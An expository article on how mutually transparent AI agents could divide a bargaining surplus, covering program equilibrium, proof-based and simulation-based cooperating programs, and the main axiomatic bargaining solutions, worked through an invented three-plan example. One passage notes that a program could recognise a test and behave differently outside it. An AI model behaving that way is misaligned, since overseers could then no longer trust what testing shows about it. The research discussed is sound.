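# How Mutually Transparent AI Agents Should Divide a Surplus

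## What problem do agents face when they can read each other's code?

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by agreeing, can agree in more than one way, and want different agreements. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to 900 dollars for a used car that its owner would sell for as little as 600. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than no sale, but each dollar added to the price shifts a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller. The surplus is their combined gain from agreeing rather than not agreeing, here 300 dollars. Employers and unions also bargain over a surplus, as do states negotiating a trade treaty. The modern theory goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) reduced such situations to a simple picture that game theorists still use.

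Software may come to do much of this bargaining. An AI agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, and might negotiate supply contracts or have access to a bank account. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives both examples and points out that training agents to be generous is often not enough, since an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if a better deal is possible. Unlike a human negotiator, an agent made of code can show the other side its source code, which lets the other side check in advance how it will respond to different actions. Two agents that do this can make binding conditional deals. They still have to choose among the many deals that would benefit both, and it is not obvious that reading each other's code helps them choose.

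### Programs that read programs

Game theorists model this kind of transparency as a program game, also known as an open-source game. Each side submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input, and its output determines what its side does. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, language models write the programs in Python. The opponent reads this code rather than the model's numerical weights, which, unlike code, are opaque.

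A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can open and compare, an observation that Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, credits to John von Neumann. A program can therefore contain a line such as "if the other program has exactly this text, carry out the deal; otherwise don't", whereas a human negotiator can only promise to behave that way. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side gains by switching programs alone. Tennenholtz proved that such pairs can sustain cooperation even in a one-off encounter where each side would profit by cheating.

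DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) acknowledge in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that this setting is idealised. They assume that each side reads the other's code perfectly, that every program finishes running, and that both sides take part. The closest cases they offer are smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that could carry out a transaction depending on what other contracts contain, and climate bills that would bind a country depending on the terms of other countries' bills.

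AI models' ability to read code is less of a worry. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave a dozen models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray a partner. The models had to say whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Guessing would have scored well above zero, since the question was yes-or-no. But these were 2025 models, and much stronger ones have followed.

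DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that both sides know both sides' payoffs, just as Nash gave each bargainer full knowledge of the other's tastes. This is a separate assumption because source code does not by itself reveal what a principal wants. It makes the puzzle cleaner. Two familiar reasons for talks to fail are bluffing about what one wants and going back on one's word, and neither is possible here.

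### What the payoffs measure

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. These numbers get their meaning from the agent's choices among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. If an agent is indifferent between getting plan X for certain and a fair coin toss between Y and Z, then X's utility is halfway between the utilities of Y and Z.

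An agent's preferences do not determine a unique set of utilities. LessWrong's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent for whom the step from vanilla ice cream to chocolate is 60 percent as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Utilities of 0, 5 and 8 express this. So do 5, 15 and 21, which come from doubling each number and adding 5, and the agent makes the same choices under either set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a utility function as unique only "up to positive affine transformation", which means that one may multiply it by any positive number and add any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, and neither is the true scale.

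This freedom is harmless with one agent but causes trouble with two, because nothing ties the unit of one agent's utility to the unit of the other's. If A and B each gain 40, we can't conclude that they gain equally without a common scale from outside their utilities, such as money or a moral judgement about how much each agent's gains count.

Nash set each party's utility to zero for the case of no cooperation, a convention that fixes the zero point of each utility scale but leaves its units arbitrary. The payoffs that follow if no agreement is reached are called the disagreement point. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, either party can bring about this outcome alone by refusing to agree, while every other outcome needs the consent of both.

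Formally, a bargaining problem consists of the set of payoff pairs that the parties can achieve, together with the disagreement point. Theorists usually assume that the set is convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Lotteries justify this assumption. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who disagree about whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the movies. If they toss a fair coin, each person's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs from the two options, so the coin toss gives the point halfway along the line between them. A biased coin can give any other point on that line.

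The Pareto frontier is the set of possible outcomes where neither party can gain unless the other loses. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for each bargaining problem.

### Three plans and two agents

In an invented example, agents A and B act for two firms that can run a joint project under any of three plans or under a lottery over the plans. If the agents fail to agree, there is no project. The last column of the table restates B's utility in units half the size, which doubles the numbers without changing B's preferences.

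| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | B's utility, smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's favourite plan | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Middle plan | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A's favourite plan | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a graph with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the Pareto frontier of this three-plan example is two straight lines. The first runs from (0, 50) to (40, 40), and along it A gains 4 for every 1 that B gives up. The second runs from (40, 40) to (100, 0), where A gains only 1.5 for every 1 that B gives up. The agents can achieve any pair of payoffs on these lines or in the area between them and the axes.

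A fair coin toss between the two extreme plans is worth (50, 25). Both agents do better with a lottery that gives the middle plan a probability of three quarters and A's favourite plan one quarter, which is worth (55, 30). The agents therefore share an interest in reaching the frontier, but their interests conflict over where on it to end up, because every move along it helps one and hurts the other.

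The middle plan is the obvious candidate because it needs no lottery and gives each agent the same number, but that equality depends on the units. In the smaller units for B, the middle plan is worth 40 to A and 80 to B. The outcome with equal numbers is now a lottery with a probability of five sevenths on the middle plan and two sevenths on A's favourite, worth about 57 to each. In the original units that is about 57 to A and 29 to B, so changing only the units has shifted the "give both the same" outcome in A's favour. Comparing each agent's payoff with the most it could get doesn't depend on the units. By that measure, the middle plan gives A 40 percent and B 80 percent, and a designer working for A's firm might well object to that.

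### Symmetric and asymmetric problems

Some bargaining problems have an obvious answer. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) defines a two-player game as symmetric if, for any achievable payoff pair (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also achievable. Swapping the players leaves the problem unchanged, so any reason one has for claiming more is equally a reason for the other. In the paper's example, two people want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If their preferences mirror each other, a fair coin toss gives both the same expected payoff and maximises the total. Every impartial standard, meaning one that ignores who is who, favours the coin toss.

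When the stakes are unequal, the standards lead to different choices. In the paper's asymmetric version, one concert yields the larger total, the other is better for whoever comes off worse, and the coin toss maximises the product of the two payoffs. A respectable principle supports each choice. Impartiality still rules out some options, since (1, 11) is not better than (15, 10) by any impartial standard, but it leaves several sensible ones.

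The three-plan example is asymmetric whatever units we choose. Both agents have the same maximum in a symmetric problem, so we would have to double B's numbers. The middle plan would then become (40, 80), and symmetry would require (80, 40) to be achievable too. But when A gets 80, B can get at most about 27.

Even without symmetry, the agents might both notice something that singles out one outcome. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have no plan for where to meet. Each tries to guess where the other will go, knowing the other is doing the same. Schelling thought their chances were good because some place may strike both as obvious, perhaps the lost and found. Such a place is a focal point, an outcome that both sides expect each other to pick because it stands out.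 It must be unique, but it doesn't have to be fair or convenient. If the store had several lost-and-found counters, the couple wouldn't know which one to choose.

Symmetry can make an outcome stand out. Schelling asked people to divide 100 dollars with a partner they could not talk to, and 36 out of 40 claimed exactly 50. In another problem, two people with incomes of 100 and 150 dollars had to share a tax bill of 25 dollars, also without talking. Schelling argued that the logic is the same, since the task could be described as splitting a 25-dollar refund. Yet 12 of 16 respondents split the bill 10 to 15, in proportion to income. When he added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most chose an even split. The samples were small, and Schelling called them unscientific, but the answers depended on how the problem was described rather than on its arithmetic.

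This fits awkwardly with the formal theory. The usual bargaining solutions take only the payoff pairs and the disagreement point as input, so, as Kıbrıs notes, two negotiations with the same payoffs get the same answer even if they differ in other ways. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* treats the two approaches as alternative ways to handle the same difficulty. One can lay down axioms that tie the outcome to the bargainers' utilities, as Nash did, or one can ask what stands out. The second approach is hard to automate. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), Schelling compared working out a focal point analytically to using a computer to tell whether a joke will be funny. If two firms train their agents separately, the agents may not find the same things obvious or fair.

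### Prediction and design

Two agents can read each other's programs, know all the payoffs, and can bind themselves to any outcome on the frontier of an asymmetric bargaining problem. Which outcome should they choose?

The question of how transparent agents should divide a surplus can be predictive or normative, a distinction Kıbrıs draws for bargaining rules in general. On the predictive reading, a rule describes where the bargainers will end up, and the test is how well it fits real negotiations. On the normative reading, a rule is advice of the kind an arbitrator gives, and the test is whether it helps the parties reach desirable agreements. Kıbrıs places Nash on the predictive side, although Nash also wrote of "fair bargains". For transparent agents, the predictive question is where capable agents would end up if each served its own principal, and the normative question is which rule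 their designers should build in.

The two depend on each other, for reasons the economist Roger Myerson explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). People can share an expectation about how a game will go only if nobody would gain by departing from it. Rationality alone yields a prediction only when exactly one expectation meets this condition. When many do, something else has to determine which one people share. Ideas of justice can do this even among entirely selfish people. In one of Myerson's examples, two people stand near an asset worth, say, 99, and each may claim it or defer. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If the asset belongs by custom to the first person, the second does best by deferring, whatever she thinks of the custom.

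So when everyone expects everyone else to follow a norm, the norm correctly predicts what they will do. Choosing a norm also requires predicting what others will accept, because a designer who builds in an admirable rule that no other agent accepts may get no agreement at all. Schelling concluded, as Myerson reports, that any theorist's favourite rule for choosing among equilibria would enforce itself once people generally accepted it. A rule's stability once adopted is therefore no reason to prefer it to its rivals, which would be stable too. An adequate answer has to give designers reasons to prefer one division, and also give reasons to expect that agents built by other people will go along with it.

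## Why does reading each other's code not settle the division?

Agents that can read each other's code can trust each other to keep a deal. Game theorists usually show this with the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so players who can't read each other's code both defect and get 1 each. Programs that can read each other's code can get 2 each, and there are several ways to write them. But the programmer always has to specify which outcome to aim for before transparency can help. Mutual cooperation is the obvious target in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but choosing a target is much harder when two agents have a surplus to divide.

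### Cooperating with a copy

The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. McAfee described it in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. It can compare the other program's text with its own because a program can reconstruct its own text by a trick called quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

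A CliqueBot defects even against a program that differs from it only in the name of one variable. If several groups of programmers each wrote their own version, the result would be what Barasz and colleagues call "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could add a list of approved programs, but would then have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

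FairBot, the alternative that Barasz and colleagues study, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, without requiring the other program's code to look any particular way. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because mutual cooperation is consistent and so is mutual defection, with neither program finding a proof. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 decides between them. It says that if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then it can prove φ itself. In symbols, the quoted claim is □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ has a proof". One would expect the system to be able to prove this claim for every statement,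 so it is surprising that it can do so only for statements it can already prove.

Let P be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and Q the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has four steps.

1. The first FairBot's code guarantees that if Q has a proof, P is true. The second's guarantees that if P has a proof, Q is true.
2. A proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of each half. So if "P and Q" has a proof, both P and Q are true.
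3. The formal system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, because they rely only on the two programs' code. It therefore proves "if 'P and Q' has a proof, then P and Q".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "P and Q". Each program's search succeeds, and both cooperate.

The two programs don't need identical source code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, but the result still holds if the limit on proof length is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since verified this limited version with the proof assistant Lean.

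FairBot's mirror image sounds friendlier, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. But swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof with the words swapped. Since two FairBots both cooperate, two of these friendlier-sounding programs both defect, given long enough searches. In each case, both programs take whichever action the programmer made them search for a proof of, so the programmer has to know that this should be cooperation.

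### Running the other program

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it is hard to prove things about the other program if it is, say, a large neural network. It may be easier to run it and see what it does. But if each program begins by running the other, each run starts another and they never finish. Oesterheld (2019) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, such as 5 percent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice.

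When two of these programs meet, each run has a 5 percent chance of stopping and otherwise starts another, so the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each run above it copies the one below, so both programs always cooperate. A player who always defects exploits the program 5 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 1.1, well below 2.

This design can sustain only a limited range of outcomes. Cooper and colleagues greatly widen the range by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which determines how deep the chain of runs will go. Each program can then run the others at every shallower depth and respond to the whole sequence of choices, as if they had been playing the game repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that work by running each other can't sustain every outcome that matching code can.

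Language models make a looser version possible. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had a model read two strategies written in ordinary English and decide whether the first would share a sum with the second or take it all. One strategy was to share with exactly those who would share back. When this strategy meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with it, and reasoning about what each side would do never ends. The model chose sharing. However, sharing in this game always meant an equal split, so the tournament couldn't show how such strategies would settle on a division.

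### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs like these. Game theorists use that name for results showing that a game has a very large set of equilibria. Each player has a payoff it can still get when the others do their best to hold it down. An outcome can be a program equilibrium if and only if the players can achieve it and it gives each of them at least that payoff.

In Tennenholtz's version, the programs randomise independently. If they share random numbers, they can also carry out joint lotteries, like those in the three-plan example. In that example, either agent can hold the other to a payoff of 0 by refusing to agree, so the theorem rules out only payoffs below 0. The example has no such payoffs, so every achievable outcome is an equilibrium.

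For any lottery over the plans, both agents can run the program "if the other program has exactly this text, carry out this lottery; otherwise refuse". An agent that switches to a different program gets 0, so it can't gain by switching. This works for the middle plan, which is worth (40, 40). It also works for a coin toss between the middle plan and A's favourite, which is worth (70, 20) on average, or between the middle plan and B's favourite, which is worth (20, 45) on average. It even works for A's favourite plan, which gives B nothing, because B would also get nothing by refusing. The outcome doesn't have to be on the Pareto frontier either. The agents could run the middle plan with probability one quarter and otherwise abandon the project. This is worth (10, 10) on average, and neither agent could do better by changing its program alone.

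Transparency also doesn't remove existing equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomise is still an equilibrium when they submit programs, since a program can ignore what it reads. Suppose A and B can't read each other's code and each names a plan, with the project going ahead only if the names match. Agreeing on any of the three plans is an equilibrium. So is a deadlock in which each names its own favourite, because switching to the other's favourite would still give it 0. All of these remain equilibria when the agents can read each other's code. Transparency helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma by adding a good outcome where there was only a bad one, but a bargaining problem already has too many equilibria.

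### Two programs with different plans

The folk theorem doesn't say how two designers who work separately arrive at the same equilibrium.

Suppose A's designer writes a program that accepts only the coin toss worth (70, 20), while B's designer writes one that accepts only the coin toss worth (20, 45). Each program reads the other and correctly finds that the other won't accept the deal it requires. Both refuse, and the outcome is (0, 0). Either designer could have gained 20 by giving in, but by the time the programs read each other, it is too late to rewrite them. Waiting to see the other program first doesn't help much, because whoever commits first can hold out for more. Rushing to commit before the other side can check also causes problems.

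Making the programs more flexible does not solve the problem, because a program that will accept any of several deals lets the other side pick its favourite among them. Suppose A's program tries (70, 20), then (40, 40), then (20, 45), and takes the first deal that B's program also accepts. If B's designer expects this, they can write a program that accepts only (20, 45). B's program then rejects the first two deals, and A gets the worst deal on its list.

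Two flexible programs can still clash. Suppose B's program has the same three deals in the opposite order. A's program finds that B's accepts (70, 20) and tries to carry out that deal, while B's program finds that A's accepts (20, 45) and tries to carry out that one. To avoid this, they need a common rule for choosing among the deals that both accept, which is the original problem again. Modal bargaining agents, which look for proofs of agreement to one deal after another, and programs that renegotiate after a clash are attempts to limit the damage.

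### If both sides reason alike

Perhaps perfect reasoners wouldn't need to coordinate on anything. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that if a problem has a single rational answer, every ideal reasoner will reach it. In a symmetric game, both players will then make the same choice, so they should pick whichever shared choice is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means cooperating. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. It doesn't apply directly to A and B, whose positions differ, but some have tried to extend it.

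*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) assumes that the players would be rational and would predict each other correctly whatever they chose. It uses these assumptions to build a procedure for eliminating outcomes. The procedure settles the following game, in which the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
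| Row 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Row 3 | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee at least 5 by choosing row 3, and the column player can guarantee at least 3 by choosing column 3. No rational player would knowingly accept less, so the procedure eliminates every outcome that gives either player less, leaving only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Both players now treat the other outcomes as impossible, which raises what they can guarantee. Row 1 guarantees 6 and column 1 guarantees 8, and (6, 8) is the only outcome that gives both players that much.

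This is a real choice between efficient outcomes, because the row player would have preferred (8, 5). But it has little to do with fairness. The column player does well because (6, 8) is the only outcome left in column 1, whereas the row player can't count on getting 8 from row 3 while (5, 6) remains.

Fourny proves that the procedure leaves at most one outcome, and that any outcome it leaves is efficient. It left an outcome in about 9 million of the 12 million games tested with three rows and three columns, and none in the rest. It also leaves none in Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each either swerves or goes straight. If they crash, each gets 0, and if both swerve, each gets 2. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. The first round strikes out the crash. Going straight then seems to guarantee each driver 3, but no outcome gives both of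 them 3, so nothing is left. The procedure also leaves no outcome in the choice between Bach and Stravinsky, which game theorists call Battle of the Sexes. Games like these most resemble dividing a surplus.

Fourny's procedure also doesn't allow ties, but when the agents play the three-plan example by naming plans, every mismatch gives both of them 0. He suggests breaking ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs, but the noise then determines the result. The procedure can strike out both extreme plans and leave the middle one if mismatches are worth slightly more than 0, but it can leave nothing if they are worth slightly less.

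*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) discusses a game in which the procedure leaves no outcome, as in Chicken. The paper objects that the procedure picks an outcome worth (10, 10) in this game when (100, 200) and (200, 100) are available, but that can't be right, because Fourny proved that the procedure's answers are efficient. Istrate's own proposal starts from the idea, loosely inspired by Kant, that one should choose the action that would be best if everyone chose it. In a Kantian program equilibrium, all players run the same program, which produces only efficient outcomes, and no other such program is better for everyone.

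This handles Battle of the Sexes well, since it leads to the fair coin toss. The players don't need a shared coin, because each can toss one and tell the other the result. They go to one concert if the coins match and to the other if they don't.

But running the same program is a very weak requirement. A and B could both run a program that carries out A's favourite plan. Istrate proves that if programs can coordinate their random choices and use the player's identity freely, a common program can produce any mixture of efficient outcomes. So he also requires the program to treat the players alike, and limits the definition to what he calls Pareto-symmetric games. Roughly, these are games in which every efficient outcome that favours one player has a mirror image that favours the other. The three-plan example doesn't qualify, because its efficient outcomes don't mirror each other, whatever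 units are used.

Istrate doubts that a useful extension to all games exists, partly because it would have to define "the same course of action" for players with different options. For A and B, it might mean gaining the same number of units, getting the same share of what each could have hoped for, or giving up the same amount. These definitions lead to different divisions, and the agents' ability to reason alike doesn't determine which definition they should use.

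### What the code may not reveal

So far the agents have known everything about each other, but in practice an agent may see only part of the other's code, or only how it behaves on some tests. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. They prove that if both players can do this, the only equilibrium outcomes (again without randomising) are those of the original game, just as if neither could see anything. Testing has this weakness if a program can recognise a test and behave differently the rest of the time.

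Even complete knowledge of an agent's strategy might not include what its principal knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries in dispute over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong, but country 1 thinks the army is probably weak and makes a low offer. If the army is strong, country 2 would like to prove it by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out and rejects the offer, and the two countries fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

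Conditional disclosure avoids this problem. Country 2 can use a program that reveals its information only if country 1's program is committed to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem showing that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player, given what it privately knows, at least what it could get if the others tried to punish it. Earlier results for players who couldn't disclose anything also required that nobody gain by lying about their private information, which sometimes rules out every efficient outcome.

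The paper also shows how to write such programs, again by having them stop with a small probability. A player can still gain a little by deviating, but if the probability is 1 percent, the gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game. A more awkward problem is that handing over source code may reveal an agent's private information before the other side has disclosed anything. An agent might keep its strategy and its information in separate modules and show only the strategy. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that erases itself if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't.

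Conditional disclosure makes more efficient outcomes available, but it does not determine how the surplus is divided. The programs still need a target outcome before they can disclose or punish. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that where several efficient outcomes are arguably fair, designers will have to coordinate on one or make their programs flexible about which one to target.

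## Which divisions do the main bargaining solutions recommend?

Programs that can carry out any deal still need a way to choose one. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects an outcome for each bargaining problem. The four best-known solutions select four different outcomes in the three-plan example.

| Solution | What it requires | A gets | B gets | How to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
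| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 40 | 40 | Middle plan |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 50 | 33.3 | Middle plan with probability 5/6, A's favourite with probability 1/6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each agent's largest possible gain | 57.1 | 28.6 | Middle plan with probability 5/7, A's favourite with probability 2/7 |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of payoffs | 100 | 0 | A's favourite plan |

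So B does best under the egalitarian solution and A does best under the utilitarian one, although this order can change in other problems.

Theorists usually defend a solution by listing properties that a good solution ought to have, called axioms, and proving that only this solution has them all. Anyone who rejects the solution must therefore reject at least one of the axioms. The proof does not establish that the axioms are right.

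### The largest product

The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises (x − d_A)(y − d_B), where x and y are the agents' payoffs and d_A and d_B are the payoffs they get if they fail to agree (the disagreement point). Only outcomes that leave neither agent worse off than disagreement are eligible.

Both disagreement payoffs in the three-plan example are 0, so we need the largest product of A's payoff x and B's payoff y. On the line between the middle plan and A's favourite, y = (200 − 2x)/3. The product x(200 − 2x)/3 is zero at x = 0 and x = 100, and it peaks halfway between them, at x = 50. B then gets 33.3, and the product is about 1,667. The product is 1,600 at the middle plan and smaller at every outcome between that plan and B's favourite.

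Along this line, A gains 1.5 for every 1 that B gives up. At the middle plan, that is 3.75 percent more for A and 2.5 percent less for B, so the product rises. At (50, 33.3), it is 3 percent more for A and 3 percent less for B, so moving further no longer raises the product.

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that any reasonable agreement should meet, which theorists now state as four axioms:

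1. Efficiency: no available outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the agents leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
3. Scale invariance: changing the units or zero point of one agent's utility doesn't change the outcome.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice.

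Nash treated the units of utility as arbitrary from the start, so he didn't list scale invariance as an assumption. He described symmetry as expressing equal bargaining skill. He justified independence by arguing that two rational people who would agree on some outcome should also be willing to agree beforehand to ignore some of the others.

The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms is short.

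1. Rescale both utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). In the three-plan example, this means dividing A's payoffs by 50 and B's by 33.3. B's favourite plan becomes (0, 1.5), the middle plan (0.8, 1.2) and A's favourite (2, 0). Scale invariance guarantees that this makes no difference to the choice.
2. No available outcome now has x + y greater than 2. If there were one, lotteries between it and (1, 1) would also be available, and those very close to (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. But 1 is the largest product.
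3. Enlarge the problem to the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle is symmetric, and (1, 1) is its only efficient outcome with equal payoffs. Efficiency and symmetry therefore require (1, 1).
4. Cut the triangle back down to the original problem, which still contains (1, 1). By independence, the choice stays at (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling gives the outcome with the largest product.

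(Nash used a large square instead of a triangle, which also covers problems with payoffs below the disagreement point.)

In the original units, the triangle in step 3 is the three-plan example plus an imaginary plan worth 66.7 to B and nothing to A. If that plan existed, B would get half of its value, or 33.3. Independence requires that B still get 33.3 when its best real plan is worth only 50, and someone could reasonably object to this.

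The Nash solution can also be derived without independence if the rule has to work for larger groups as well. *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) presents a proof by Terje Lensberg that uses a stability axiom instead. Suppose several agents reach an agreement and all but two take their payoffs and leave. If the remaining two bargain again over what is left, they should get the same payoffs as before. Together with efficiency, scale invariance, equal treatment whatever the agents' names, and continuity (small changes to the problem don't make the outcome jump), this axiom again selects the division that maximizes the product of the agents' gains.

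### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reached a different outcome by keeping efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replacing independence with a monotonicity axiom. Under the simplest version of this axiom, neither agent should end up with less if new outcomes become available and each agent's largest possible gain stays the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky used a slightly stronger version, but according to Kıbrıs, Alvin Roth showed in 1979 that the simpler one is enough.

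The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose A and B discover a fourth plan worth (80, 30). A's largest possible payoff is still 100 and B's is still 50. The new plan has the largest product, 2,400, so the Nash solution moves from (50, 33.3) to (80, 30), and discovering the plan lowers B's payoff by 3.3.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution avoids this by giving both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Let a_A be the most that A can get without pushing B below its disagreement payoff, and define a_B in the same way. The solution is the efficient outcome at which

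(x − d_A)/(a_A − d_A) = (y − d_B)/(a_B − d_B).

In the three-plan example this means x/100 = y/50, or y = x/2. Setting x/2 equal to (200 − 2x)/3 gives x = 400/7, or about 57.1, and y = 200/7, or about 28.6. Each agent gets four sevenths of its maximum. With the fourth plan, the solution moves to (66.7, 33.3), which is better for both agents.

Nash's proof put the problem inside a larger symmetric one, while the proof for this solution puts a smaller symmetric one inside the problem.

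1. Rescale both utilities so that disagreement is worth 0 and each agent's maximum is 1. The proposed solution now gives both agents the same number, k. In the three-plan example k is 4/7.
2. Consider the smaller problem with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require (k, k).
3. Add back the rest of the original outcomes. The maxima are still 1, so by monotonicity neither agent gets less than k.
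4. No outcome in the original problem gives one agent more than k and the other at least k. The choice is therefore (k, k).

This solution in turn violates independence. If B's favourite plan is no longer available, the most B can get is 40, the value of the middle plan. The outcome (57.1, 28.6) is still available, but equal fractions now require x/100 = y/40, which gives (62.5, 25). B gets 3.6 less because the agents lost a plan that neither was going to use. The Nash solution stays at (50, 33.3).

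Despite these differences, both rules guarantee each agent at least half of its largest possible gain. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, k can't be less than 1/2, because a fair coin toss between the two extremes gives each agent half of its maximum. For Nash's rule, step 2 of his proof shows that no outcome has x + y greater than 2, so neither agent's largest possible gain is more than twice what it gets. In the three-plan example, A is therefore guaranteed at least 50 and B at least 25. The egalitarian solution gives A less than 50, and the utilitarian solution gives B less than 25.

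### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution is the best outcome at which x − d_A = y − d_B. In the three-plan example, this is the middle plan, because any equal payoff above 40 would lie beyond the Pareto frontier.

This rule needs a common scale for the agents' utilities, as the subtitle of Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, indicates. Changing the units of one agent's utility changes the recommended division, but adding a constant doesn't, because the rule depends only on gains.

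The egalitarian solution gives up scale invariance but satisfies a much stronger kind of monotonicity. Neither agent loses when new outcomes become available, even if one agent's largest possible gain changes. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule fails this test. In the version of the example without B's favourite plan, their rule gives A 62.5. Adding the plan reduces this to 57.1, even though the agents can still do everything they could do before. The egalitarian solution is (40, 40) in both versions.

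Kıbrıs gives the uniqueness proof for two agents, using strong monotonicity, symmetry, invariance to changes of zero point, and a weak form of efficiency.

1. Shift both utilities so that disagreement is worth 0. Let e be the most that both agents can get equally. In the three-plan example e is 40.
2. Consider the square with corners (0, 0), (e, 0), (e, e) and (0, e). By symmetry and efficiency, the choice in this smaller problem is (e, e).
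3. Add back the remaining outcomes. By strong monotonicity, neither agent gets less than e.
4. If (e, e) is on the Pareto frontier, no other outcome gives both agents at least e, so the choice has to be (e, e).

The condition in step 4 does not always hold. Suppose the only plans were worth (10, 10) and (30, 10). The egalitarian solution is (10, 10), although A could gain another 20 without making B worse off. The rule is therefore only weakly efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for both agents. A small extra step in the proof covers these cases. A designer could amend the rule to let A take the extra 20, but it would then no longer be strongly monotonic.

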